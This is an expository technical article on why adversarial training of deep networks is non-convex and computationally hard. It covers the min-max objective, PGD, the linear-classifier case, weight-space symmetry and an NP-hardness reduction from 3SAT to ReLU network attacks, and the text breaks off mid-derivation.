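# Non-convexity and computational hardness in adversarial training of deep networks

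## The adversarial training objective and the terms needed to discuss it

Adversarial training trains a classifier to give the right answer even after someone makes a small, deliberately harmful change to its input. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's weights until it makes few errors on a set of examples. Adversarial training first alters each example, within a fixed limit, into the version that the current network handles worst, and then adjusts the weights on the altered examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an early form of the method that requires little computation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form that researchers still start from. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*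 (2026), adversarial training remains the dominant defense.

Adversarial training nests one optimization problem inside another. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve either problem exactly for deep networks, but the training often works well enough to be useful. Researchers' knowledge of this comes from theorems about worst-case networks and measurements on trained networks, which can seem contradictory until the terms are clear.

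### Classifier, loss and perturbation set

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one of a finite number of labels. In a neural network, this function depends on many numbers called weights, written together as θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

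*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines an adversarial example for x as an input x′ within distance ε of x that the classifier labels differently from x. If no such input exists, the classifier is locally robust at x. Distance usually means the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel can move up or down by as much as ε. The other common choice is the ℓ₂ norm, or Euclidean length. The perturbation set S is the set of all allowed changes δ. For the ℓ∞ norm, it is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

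The cube roughly approximates the set of changes that would not fool a person. Marro and Lombardi, like most of the literature, accept this simplification for small enough ε. Ordinary networks fail badly within such cubes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

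### The objective

For training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The maximum on the right is the inner problem, which is to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most for fixed weights and one example. Its value, as a function of θ, is the worst-case loss. The outer problem is to choose θ to minimize the average worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective with an expectation over the whole distribution of examples. The formula above instead uses an average over n examples, because a training program can compute only the average. The literature calls any procedure that picks δ "the adversary".

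A low enough worst-case loss guarantees that the network classifies every point of x + S correctly. If the cross-entropy is below log 2 (about 0.693) at all of these points, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half at each of them. This guarantee depends on the true maximum of the loss over x + S. The loss at any particular x + δ is only a lower bound on that maximum, so if a search finds only low losses, the network may be robust or the search may have missed a harmful perturbation.

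### One training step

The standard search is projected gradient descent, PGD for short. (It climbs, despite the name, because the aim is to raise the loss.) It moves from one altered input to the next by the rule

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The rule keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the perturbation set, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the one-step version, with α equal to ε and no random start.

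Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, lay out the training loop in three steps. With the random start that the 2017 paper adds, they are:

1. Draw a batch of examples and their labels from the training set.
2. For each example, start at a random point of x + S and run a fixed number of PGD steps, leaving θ alone.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered inputs, and move θ a small distance against it.

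The loop then repeats with a new batch. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they ran 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. They ran PGD only once per batch, since each example gets a new random start the next time it is used. Each PGD step needs its own gradient and the weight update needs one more, so adversarial training computes 8 gradients per batch for CIFAR10 and 41 for MNIST, compared with one in ordinary training.

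The CIFAR10 results of Mądry and colleagues show the benefit of this extra work. After ordinary training, their wider network correctly classified 95.2% of clean test images but only 3.5% of images altered by PGD. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The 45.8% was measured against a 20-step attack, and accuracy against a 7-step attack was 50.0%. Because the longer search found more failures, accuracy against a perfect adversary may be lower than 45.8%, but it cannot be higher.

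Step 3 assumes that the altered input is fixed, although changing θ would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut under conditions that deep networks violate. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, but relied on the observation that the training loss still fell steadily.

### Convexity and local search

PGD and gradient descent on the weights are both local searches: at each moment they use only the slope at the current point. Whether local search can go wrong depends on the shape of the function. A function f is convex if, for any two points a and b and any t between 0 and 1,

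$$f\big((1-t)\,a + t\,b\big) \;\le\; (1-t)\,f(a) + t\,f(b).$$

In other words, the straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. A function is concave if the inequality is reversed, as with a dome. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, as the cube S does.

A local minimum is a point where the function's value is no higher than at any nearby point, and a global minimum is a point where it is no higher than anywhere else in the domain. For a convex function on a convex set, every local minimum is global. Suppose a is a local minimum and some point b has f(b) < f(a). By the convexity inequality, the value of f at the point (1−t)a + tb, for t between 0 and 1, is at most (1−t) f(a) + t f(b), which is less than f(a) as soon as t is above 0. Points arbitrarily close to a therefore have lower values, which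 contradicts the assumption that a is a local minimum. So a descent method that gets stuck at a local minimum of a convex function has found a global minimum.

With the sign reversed, the same argument applies to maximizing a concave function, but not to maximizing a convex one. For example, on the interval from −1 to 2, z² has a local maximum of 1 at the left end and a global maximum of 4 at the right end. A local ascent method that starts at −0.5 will stop at the left end. Adversarial training would therefore be in the easy case if the worst-case loss were convex in θ and the loss were concave in δ. Writers use "non-convex" loosely for the failure of either condition.

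Non-convexity removes the guarantee that local search succeeds, but only a result about all possible methods could rule out a cleverer one. Papers often infer hardness directly from non-convexity. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for instance, argues that the inner problem's exact optimum is very difficult to find because the problem is non-convex. The conclusion is right for general networks, but it does not follow from non-convexity alone.

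### What "hard" means

Such results come from computational complexity theory, which mostly studies decision problems, or questions with a yes-or-no answer. The decision version of the inner problem is whether an adversarial example exists for a given network, input x and ε. Each choice of network, x and ε is an instance of the problem. If the decision version is hard, so is the maximization, because with two classes an adversarial example exists when the worst-case cross-entropy exceeds log 2 (ignoring exact ties between the labels), so anyone who could compute the maximum could also solve the decision problem.

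An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of the instance, which here is the length of a full description of the network and the input. Theorists use this as a rough test of whether a computation is feasible. Trying every way to raise or lower each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by ε is far from feasible, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. A fixed number of PGD steps easily runs in polynomial time, but PGD is not guaranteed to find the right answer.

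A reduction translates one problem into another. If a polynomial-time algorithm turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, then a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that attacking networks is hard, one must therefore start from a problem already believed to be hard and encode its instances as networks to attack. Translating attacks into another hard problem would not show that attacking networks is hard.

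The class NP contains the decision problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time program can check. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is in NP, at least when inputs have a fixed finite precision, as digital images do, because the example itself is the proof and can be checked by running the network on it once. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

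NP-hardness describes the worst instances of a problem. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem correctly on every instance, but vast families of instances may still be easy. Marro and Lombardi, who show that attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard, say that they chose the networks their reduction needs without considering how likely such networks are to arise naturally. This does not weaken their theorem, but the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a particular trained network is a hard instance, and a measurement on that network cannot refute the theorem.

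The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers, rather than yes-answers, have short, checkable proofs. Deciding whether a classifier is locally robust at x is in coNP because a single adversarial example proves that it is not robust. The obvious proof that it is robust checks every point of the perturbation set, and theorists expect that, for general ReLU networks, some robust instances have no short proof at all. An attack tries to find an adversarial example, while certification tries to prove that none exists, so a failed attack certifies robustness only if it was exhaustive. Choosing robust weights appears to be harder still and belongs to other complexity classes.

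### The easy case: a linear classifier

Both problems are tractable in one setting. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score wᵀx + b. The margin of an example is y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Take a loss of the form h(margin), where h is convex and never increases, usually the logistic loss h(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …). Each coordinate contributes its own term, independently of the others, so the adversary can treat them one at a time. With an ℓ∞ budget the most damaging choice is δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Since h never increases, the lowest margin gives the highest loss:

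$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} h\big(y(w^\top (x+\delta) + b)\big) \;=\; h\big(y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big),$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

With w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the absolute values of the weights sum to 1.0, so the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 0.1. For an example with label +1, that perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and its three coordinates lower the margin by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If b = 0 and x = (1, 1, 1), the margin drops from 0.4 to 0.3 and the logistic loss rises from 0.513 to 0.554. The classifier is locally robust at any correctly classified example whose margin exceeds 0.1, and one addition and one comparison are enough to certify this.

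Goodfellow and colleagues noted that their fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression, because the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere in the cube of allowed perturbations. For a logistic regression model trained to distinguish threes from sevens, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for any norm, replacing the sum of absolute values with the dual norm of w. For an ℓ₂ budget, the dual norm is also the Euclidean length, and the example above would lose about 0.062 instead of 0.1.

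The logistic loss is convex in δ, so the inner problem here maximizes a convex function, which the test given earlier classifies as unsuited to local search. The problem still has a one-line solution because h is applied to a margin that is linear in δ, so non-concavity alone does not make the inner problem hard.

The outer problem stays convex. The worst-case margin is a linear function of the weights minus a multiple of a norm, and norms are convex, so it is concave in (w, b). A convex, nonincreasing function of a concave function is convex, and averaging over examples keeps it convex. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) contains a similar short proof for linear regression with squared error.

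A more general argument needs no closed form. At each fixed δ the loss is convex in the weights, and the worst-case loss is the maximum of these convex functions over δ. At the midpoint between two weight vectors, each function is at most the average of its values at the endpoints, and so at most the average of the two worst-case losses. Their maximum obeys the same bound, and the same argument works at any other point on the segment, with a weighted average. Taking a maximum over inputs therefore preserves convexity in the weights, so the min-max form is not what makes adversarial training of deep networks hard.

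Convex problems can still be slow to solve. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted an adversarially trained linear regression to the genomes of 504 lines of wheat. A general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day, while their own method took less than five minutes. The difference is only in speed, since either program would reach a global optimum if left to run.

Neither argument holds when a deep network replaces wᵀx. The score is no longer linear in δ, so the most damaging change to one pixel depends on the changes to the others. The loss at a fixed δ is also, in general, no longer convex in θ.

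## Why both problems are non-linear and non-convex

A deep network makes both the inner and the outer problem non-linear, non-convex and non-smooth. For general networks, both are also computationally hard, but this requires separate proofs because none of the other three properties makes a problem hard by itself.

### Four properties to keep apart

A function is linear, in the loose sense used here, if equal steps in the input always produce equal steps in the output. Most functions are non-linear, but non-linearity alone adds little difficulty to optimization. For example, the logistic loss is non-linear in the weights of a linear classifier, and gradient descent still minimizes it.

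A function is smooth if it has a slope everywhere and the slope changes gradually. The ReLU function max(0, z) is not smooth because it has a kink at 0. Kinks slow gradient methods, but reformulating the problem sometimes removes them. For example, the worst-case loss of a linear classifier contains the norm ‖w‖₁, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the norm with an extra variable that must be at least as large as the norm, up to scaling. The new problem is to minimize a smooth convex function over a convex set. After k steps, projected gradient descent on this problem has an error of order at most 1/k, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on the original.

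Non-convexity is a bigger obstacle than non-linearity. Non-convex problems are hard in general, and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, notes that minimizing even a degree-four polynomial is NP-hard. But some non-convex problems are easy, and Ma works through one of them, finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix.

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a direction that M stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Suppose M is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue and v₁ its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Ma finds v₁ by minimizing

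$$g(x) = \tfrac12 \lVert M - xx^\top \rVert_F^2,$$

which is half the sum of the squared entries of M − xxᵀ. The minimum lies at √λ₁ v₁ and also at −√λ₁ v₁. Halfway between these two points is the zero vector, where g is higher by λ₁²/2, so g is not convex.

Local search succeeds anyway. The gradient of g vanishes only where Mx = ‖x‖²x, so x is either zero or an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ = ‖x‖². If λ is smaller than λ₁, then x is perpendicular to v₁, and the curvature of g along v₁ is a positive multiple of λ − λ₁, which is negative. A small step along v₁ in either direction therefore lowers g, so the only local minima are the two global ones. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) uses the same example and calls the other stationary points strict saddles, because the function curves downward in at least one direction there. This downward curvature matters because, as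 Ma warns, some functions have no bad local minima and still can't be minimized by any efficient method.

Convex problems can be hard too. A copositive program minimizes a linear function over a convex set of matrices A for which xᵀAx ≥ 0 whenever x has no negative entries. *Computational complexity of sum-of-squares bounds for copositive programs* (2025) points out that such programs are NP-hard in general because they can express classical hard graph problems. Every local minimum of a copositive program is global, but nobody has an efficient way to work with the constraint set.

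### The loss as a function of the input

A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a hyperplane and an affine function on the other. When the set of active units is fixed, the whole network is a single affine map. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear in its input. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the number of pieces as the smallest number of connected open regions that cover the input space, except for their boundaries, such that the function is affine on each region.

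PGD would be safe if the loss were concave in δ. But max(0, z) is convex, so a hidden unit contributes a convex term where its output weight is positive and a concave term where it is negative. The sum of such terms is usually neither. Even when every term has the convenient sign for a minimizer, the adversary, who wants a maximum, can go wrong. Take the loss

$$\ell(\delta) = \max(0,\, \delta - 0.1) + \max(0,\, 0.1 - \delta), \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1.$$

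This is the distance from δ to 0.1, a V with its lowest point at 0.1. It has local maxima of 0.9 at δ = 1 and 1.1 at δ = −1. An ascent that starts at δ = 0.2 follows the slope of +1 to the right and stops at δ = 1, where the loss is 0.9. The slope along this path gives no indication that the perturbation at δ = −1 is worse.

Ascent from a starting point drawn uniformly from the interval reaches the lower maximum 45% of the time. Ten independent starts would all miss the higher maximum about once in 3,000 attempts, so in one dimension restarts solve the problem with little computation. Starting at the unaltered input, δ = 0, also works here, because the slope there is −1 and the ascent leads to the global maximum.

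*Understanding the Convergence of Adversarial Training for Overparameterized Linear Neural Networks* (Thaker, 2019) shows that the same is true of linear networks of any input dimension with squared loss. Let w be the network's overall weight vector. A perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε can shift the output by up to ε‖w‖ in either direction, and the loss is half the square of the shifted error. The loss again has one valley, the set of inputs on which the output equals the label, and if this valley cuts through the perturbation set, there is a local maximum on each side. Gradient ascent from the unaltered input finds the higher one, unless the error there is exactly zero, in which case the gradient is zero too.

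Thaker also found that random starts get worse as training goes on. Training moves the valley towards the data points, until it splits the perturbation set nearly in half. But ending on the wrong side also matters less, because the two maxima differ by 2|r|ε‖w‖, which shrinks with the error r if the weights stay about the same size.

The original image is an unreliable starting point for the inner maximisation in deep networks. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that point partly against the gradient at that image, so the loss initially falls in those directions. They also tested concavity fairly directly by running PGD from many random points around the same image and measuring the loss along the straight segments between the local maxima it reached. A concave loss would be at least as high in the middle of each segment as at its lower end, but the measured loss was convex,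 highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. The inner problem is therefore non-concave in trained networks as well as constructed ones.

### Why maximizing a convex function leads to corners

Both maxima of the V were at ends of the interval. By the convexity inequality, a convex function on an interval is never higher at an inside point than at the higher of the two ends. For a convex function on a box with d coordinates, we can start at any point and move one coordinate at a time to whichever of its ends gives the higher value, holding the others fixed. No move lowers the function's value, so after d moves the point is at a corner at least as high as the starting point. Some corner is therefore a global maximum, as *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* (2018) also notes.

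The walk finds a corner, but it may be a poor one, because the better end for one coordinate can depend on the values of the others. For a linear classifier it does not, which is why the sign formula works. In general there are 2ᵈ corners to compare. *A Geometric Perspective on Polynomially Solvable Convex Maximization* (2026) calls enumerating them the naive strategy and studies cases that do not require it. It gives a polynomial-time method for certain constraint sets when the objective depends on the input only through a fixed number of linear combinations. The linear classifier, with a single combination, is the simplest objective of this kind.

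Without such structure, the corners can encode a hard problem. Maximizing xᵀMx over the unit ball is easy, because the leading eigenvector of M is a solution. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimization for machine learning, shows that the problem becomes NP-hard when a cube replaces the ball. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. One way to translate MAX-CUT into this form is to give each vertex i a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1 and add up (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4 over all edges. At a corner of the cube, every coordinate is −1 or 1, so an edge contributes 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise. The sum is convex, so some corner maximizes it, and that corner gives a best division of the graph.

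The ball and the cube are the two usual perturbation sets, so the choice of norm alone can determine whether a quadratic objective is easy or NP-hard to optimize. *Elliptic polytopes and invariant norms of linear operators* (2021) reports that even finding an approximate solution over the cube is NP-hard. It also constructs, for every dimension N, a polyhedron with fewer than 2N faces on which a simple quadratic has at least 2ᴺ⁻² local maxima, all with different values, and a local search can stop at any of them. These results don't prove hardness for neural networks, whose losses are not arbitrary quadratics. Proving that takes a separate reduction from the logic problem 3SAT.

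A ReLU network's loss need not be convex in δ, so its maximum need not be at a corner of the cube. For example, if both plus signs in front of the ReLU terms in the V are changed to minus signs, the maximum moves to the kink at 0.1. Within a single linear piece, the two-class problem can be solved in polynomial time. The margin is linear there and the part of the cube inside the piece is a polytope, so minimizing the margin is a linear program. The remaining task is to find the piece that contains the smallest margin over the whole cube.

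### Swapping two hidden units

The outer problem is generally not convex in the weights θ, as Cevher notes in the lecture slides *Optimization Challenges in Adversarial Machine Learning*. This is because the loss at a fixed input is already non-convex in θ. The maximum over perturbations is not the source of the non-convexity, since it preserves convexity in θ.

A network with two hidden units is enough to prove it. Let

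$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0,\, w_1 x) + v_2 \max(0,\, w_2 x),$$

with (w₁, v₁) = (1, 1) and (w₂, v₂) = (−1, −1). For positive x only the first unit is on and for negative x only the second, and in both cases f(x) = x. The training set has two examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)), and ε = 0.25.

The adversary moves each input towards zero, to 0.75 and −0.75. Both margins fall to 0.75, so the average worst-case loss is 0.25. Swapping the two hidden units, so that (w₁, v₁) = (−1, −1) and (w₂, v₂) = (1, 1), gives a different point in weight space but the same function, and therefore the same worst-case loss. Halfway between the two points every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input and has a loss of 1. A convex function could be at most 0.25 at the midpoint, so the worst-case loss is not convex in the weights.

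On the segment of weights (t, t), with t between −1 and 1, the network computes t²x and its worst-case loss is 1 − 0.75t². The loss is 0.25 at both ends, where the network computes the same function, but rises to 1 at the midpoint, so it is non-convex. With ε = 0 the loss becomes 1 − t², so ordinary training is non-convex for the same reason.

The argument also applies to networks with more than two hidden units. If we average the weights of any network with one hidden layer over all orderings of its hidden units, every unit ends up with the same weights, so the layer is equivalent to a single unit. If the worst-case loss were convex, the averaged network's loss would be no higher than the original's, so a network with many hidden units could never achieve a lower loss than a network with one. In the example above, a single unit outputs zero for all positive or all negative inputs, which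 gives a loss of 1 on one of the two examples and an average loss of at least 0.5.

Reordering the units within the hidden layers of a larger network gives many equivalent copies of the same weight setting. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives the number of copies as the product of the factorials of the hidden-layer widths, provided that no two units in a layer have identical weights. Two hidden layers of ten units each give about 1.3 × 10¹³ copies.

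Some researchers have argued that these symmetries are the only source of non-convexity that matters between trained networks. Sharma, Kwok, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish a weak and a strong version of this claim. In the weak version, for any two trained networks, some reordering of units removes the rise in loss on the line between them. In the strong version, each network has a single reordering that works with all the other networks at once. Only the strong version would make the loss surface convex once the symmetry is accounted for. Their evidence for a single reordering is narrower, showing that it aligns two networks at successive stages of training or of pruning.

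*Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) provides related evidence for adversarial training. It trained curves to have low worst-case loss between pairs of adversarially trained CIFAR100 networks, running PGD at each point of the curve. Curves between unaligned networks crossed a loss barrier, and matching the networks' hidden units beforehand greatly reduced it. The paper attributes the barrier mostly to weight symmetry. This result is suggestive, but it does not test convexity, because convexity concerns straight lines and these curves can bend.

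### What depth adds

Symmetry cannot fully explain the non-convexity across all of weight space, because a network with one hidden unit has no units to swap and its loss is still non-convex. Let f(x) = v max(0, wx), with a single example x = 1 labelled −1 and ε = 0.25 as before. The weights (w, v) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give the zero function and a loss of 1. Their midpoint (1, 1) gives f(x) = x for positive x, so the adversary raises the input to 1.25 and the loss is 2.25. The non-convexity comes from the product vw, which curves upward when v and w grow together and downward when one grows as the other shrinks.

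Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by another set of weights. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) analyzes the ordinary hinge loss by dividing weight space into cells, within which each training example activates a fixed set of units. Inside a cell, the loss is a sum of products with at most one factor from each layer, so it is linear in any one layer's weights while the others stay fixed. Wherever such a function curves, it curves upward in some direction and downward in another. Local minima can therefore occur only at kinks or where the loss is flat. The worst-case loss has additional kinks where the worst perturbation switches.

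Some of the flat minima are sub-optimal. Laurent and von Brecht show that with one hidden layer of ReLU units and linearly separable data, the sub-optimal minima are those where some example activates no hidden unit. The two-unit network has such a minimum when all four weights are 1, so that f(x) = 2 max(0, x). The example at 1 has zero loss even after the attack. The example at −1 activates neither unit anywhere in its perturbation set, so its loss is 1, and no small change in the weights alters that. Gradient descent stays there with an average worst-case loss of 0.5, although other weights, such as any that make f(x) = 4x/3, have zero worst-case loss. Products alone would not cause this, since deep linear networks have the products but no ReLUs, and Laurent and von Brecht prove that every local minimum of these networks is global, much as in the eigenvector problem.

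*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) makes the problem convex for two-layer ReLU networks that are wide enough by choosing different variables. Its program replaces numbered units with one pair of vectors for each pattern of training examples that a unit could switch on. Networks that differ only in the order of their units then become the same point, and the product of a unit's two layers of weights becomes a single variable. So the non-convexity comes from describing the network by its weights. The number of patterns, and therefore the size of the convex program, can be enormous, so in practice the method samples a few thousand patterns.

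Depth also makes the inner problem harder by multiplying the linear pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, gives a construction in which each layer of four units folds the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself four times, and the next layer repeats the pattern on every fold. After L layers there are 4ᴸ pieces. Ten layers, or 40 units, make 1,048,576 pieces, while a single hidden layer of 40 units makes at most 41 when the input is one-dimensional, because each unit adds at most one kink. With many input dimensions, even a single layer of n units can have close to 2ⁿ pieces.

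These are maxima, and typical networks seem to be far below them. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that at random initialization the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. It does not prove this for trained networks, but in its experiments the counts for those were also far below exponential.

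## NP-hardness of finding the worst perturbation

Deciding whether some allowed perturbation changes the label a ReLU network gives an input is NP-complete. This is the decision version of the inner problem, so unless P = NP, no algorithm, even one that avoids checking every linear piece, can find the worst perturbation in polynomial time for every ReLU network.

### From verification to attacks

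*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the first result, which covers the broader problem of verifying properties of ReLU networks, where a property is a statement about all inputs in some region. It showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Its test case was 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The naive method splits every ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case, which can produce 2³⁰⁰ linear subproblems, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

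Local robustness is one such property, where the region is a small ball around a single input. But a special case of a hard problem can be easy, so the hardness result for general properties does not imply that finding the worst perturbation is hard.

In Lemma 2 of *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove that the inner problem is NP-hard in one setting. For some weights, it is NP-hard to maximize the loss of a ReLU network over a box, where each coordinate of the perturbation has its own lower and upper limit. They assume that a polynomial-time program can evaluate the loss and check whether a perturbation lies in the box. Their proof, whose substance they credit to Katz and colleagues, uses the problem of deciding whether some perturbation in the box raises the loss to at least b. With suitable scaling of the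 weights and the box, the logic problem 3SAT can be solved with a polynomial number of calls to a program that decides this.

In the lemma, "for some weights" refers to a family of networks that grow with the formulas they encode. No single fixed network is NP-hard to attack, because it has a fixed number of linear pieces, and solving one linear program per piece and per wrong label is enough to decide whether the label can change.

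Marro and Lombardi proved that, given a ReLU classifier, an input x and a radius ε, it is NP-complete to decide whether a perturbation of ℓ∞ norm at most ε can change the classifier's label (Theorem 3.1). Corollaries extend this to the ℓₚ norm for every finite p, and to targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. Replacing the ℓ∞ cube with a Euclidean ball makes the problem easy for quadratic objectives, but it remains NP-complete for ReLU networks.

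The proof builds a network that evaluates a logic formula. The input to attack is (½, …, ½), and the network treats a coordinate above ½ as "true" and any other as "false". The ℓ₂ ball of radius ½ does not reach the corners of the cube, but points nearer the centre encode the same assignments because only the side of ½ each coordinate is on matters. To turn a coordinate into a truth value, the network uses the step (max(0, z) − max(0, z − μ))/μ, where μ is the smallest gap between two inputs that the computer can represent. For pixels with 256 levels between 0 and 1, this step has a slope of 255, and finer precision makes it steeper. A more recent construction avoids these steep slopes, so the hardness does not depend on them.

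### Why attacking is in NP and certifying in coNP

With inputs of fixed precision, an adversarial example is itself a short proof that one exists. If inputs can be any real numbers, an adversarial example might take too many digits to write down. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes the standard remedy, which is to use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as the proof instead. Once the list is fixed, the network is an affine map, and the requirements that the input lies in the box, that each ReLU is in its listed state and that the label changes are all linear inequalities. A linear program can check in polynomial time whether some input meets them. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, use the closely related fact that if any suitable input exists, there is one whose coordinates are fractions with polynomially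 many digits.

Wurm remarks that papers on verification have repeatedly proved this hardness result for a decade, although it follows from a theorem Sontag published in 1985. The theorem concerns statements about real numbers that use only addition, comparison and fixed rational coefficients. Deciding whether some choice of numbers makes such a statement true is NP-complete, and each further alternation between "for some" and "for all" raises the problem one level in the polynomial hierarchy.

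Certifying robustness is the complement of the attack problem, so it is coNP-complete, as Marro and Lombardi note. Theorists therefore expect some robust classifiers to have no short proof of robustness, since otherwise every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. In papers that call verification "NP-complete", the term refers to the search for an input that violates the property.

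### Four ReLUs per clause

A 3SAT instance is a formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. Let u be the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied, so u = 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

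Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns such a formula into a network with one hidden layer. Every weight has absolute value at most 1, and every hidden unit has at most three inputs. The paper is a July technical report written with substantial help from language models, but the proof of the part used here is short enough to check by hand.

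Each variable Xᵢ gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The literal Xᵢ has the value xᵢ, and its negation has the value 1 − xᵢ. A clause whose literals have the values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ uses four ReLUs and adds

$$\frac23\sum_{j=1}^{3}\max\!\left(0,\;\ell_j-\tfrac12\right)\;-\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3}{3}-\frac13\right)$$

to the output g(x). The three units in the sum reward literals that are closer to true than to false. The last one, the overflow unit, takes back the surplus when more than one literal is true. At a corner of the box, where every variable is exactly 0 or 1, the contributions are as follows.

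| True literals in the clause | Three literal units | Overflow unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The output at a corner is therefore one third of the number of satisfied clauses, and the best corner has the value (m − u)/3. The theorem is that no other point of the box does better:

$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^n} g(x)=\frac{m-u}{3}.$$

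Soltanalian proves this by summing over the whole formula. A clause-by-clause proof is shorter and also shows how gradient ascent behaves on the network.

Let dⱼ be the distance from ℓⱼ to the nearer of 0 and 1. If ℓⱼ is at most ½, then dⱼ = ℓⱼ and the literal unit is off. If ℓⱼ is above ½, then dⱼ = 1 − ℓⱼ and the unit contributes (2ℓⱼ − 1)/3. In both cases the contribution is (ℓⱼ − dⱼ)/3. Write L for the average of the three literal values and D for d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The literal units together contribute L − D/3, and L − max(0, L − ⅓) is the smaller of L and ⅓, so the whole clause contributes

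$$\min\!\left(L,\tfrac13\right)-\frac{D}{3}.$$

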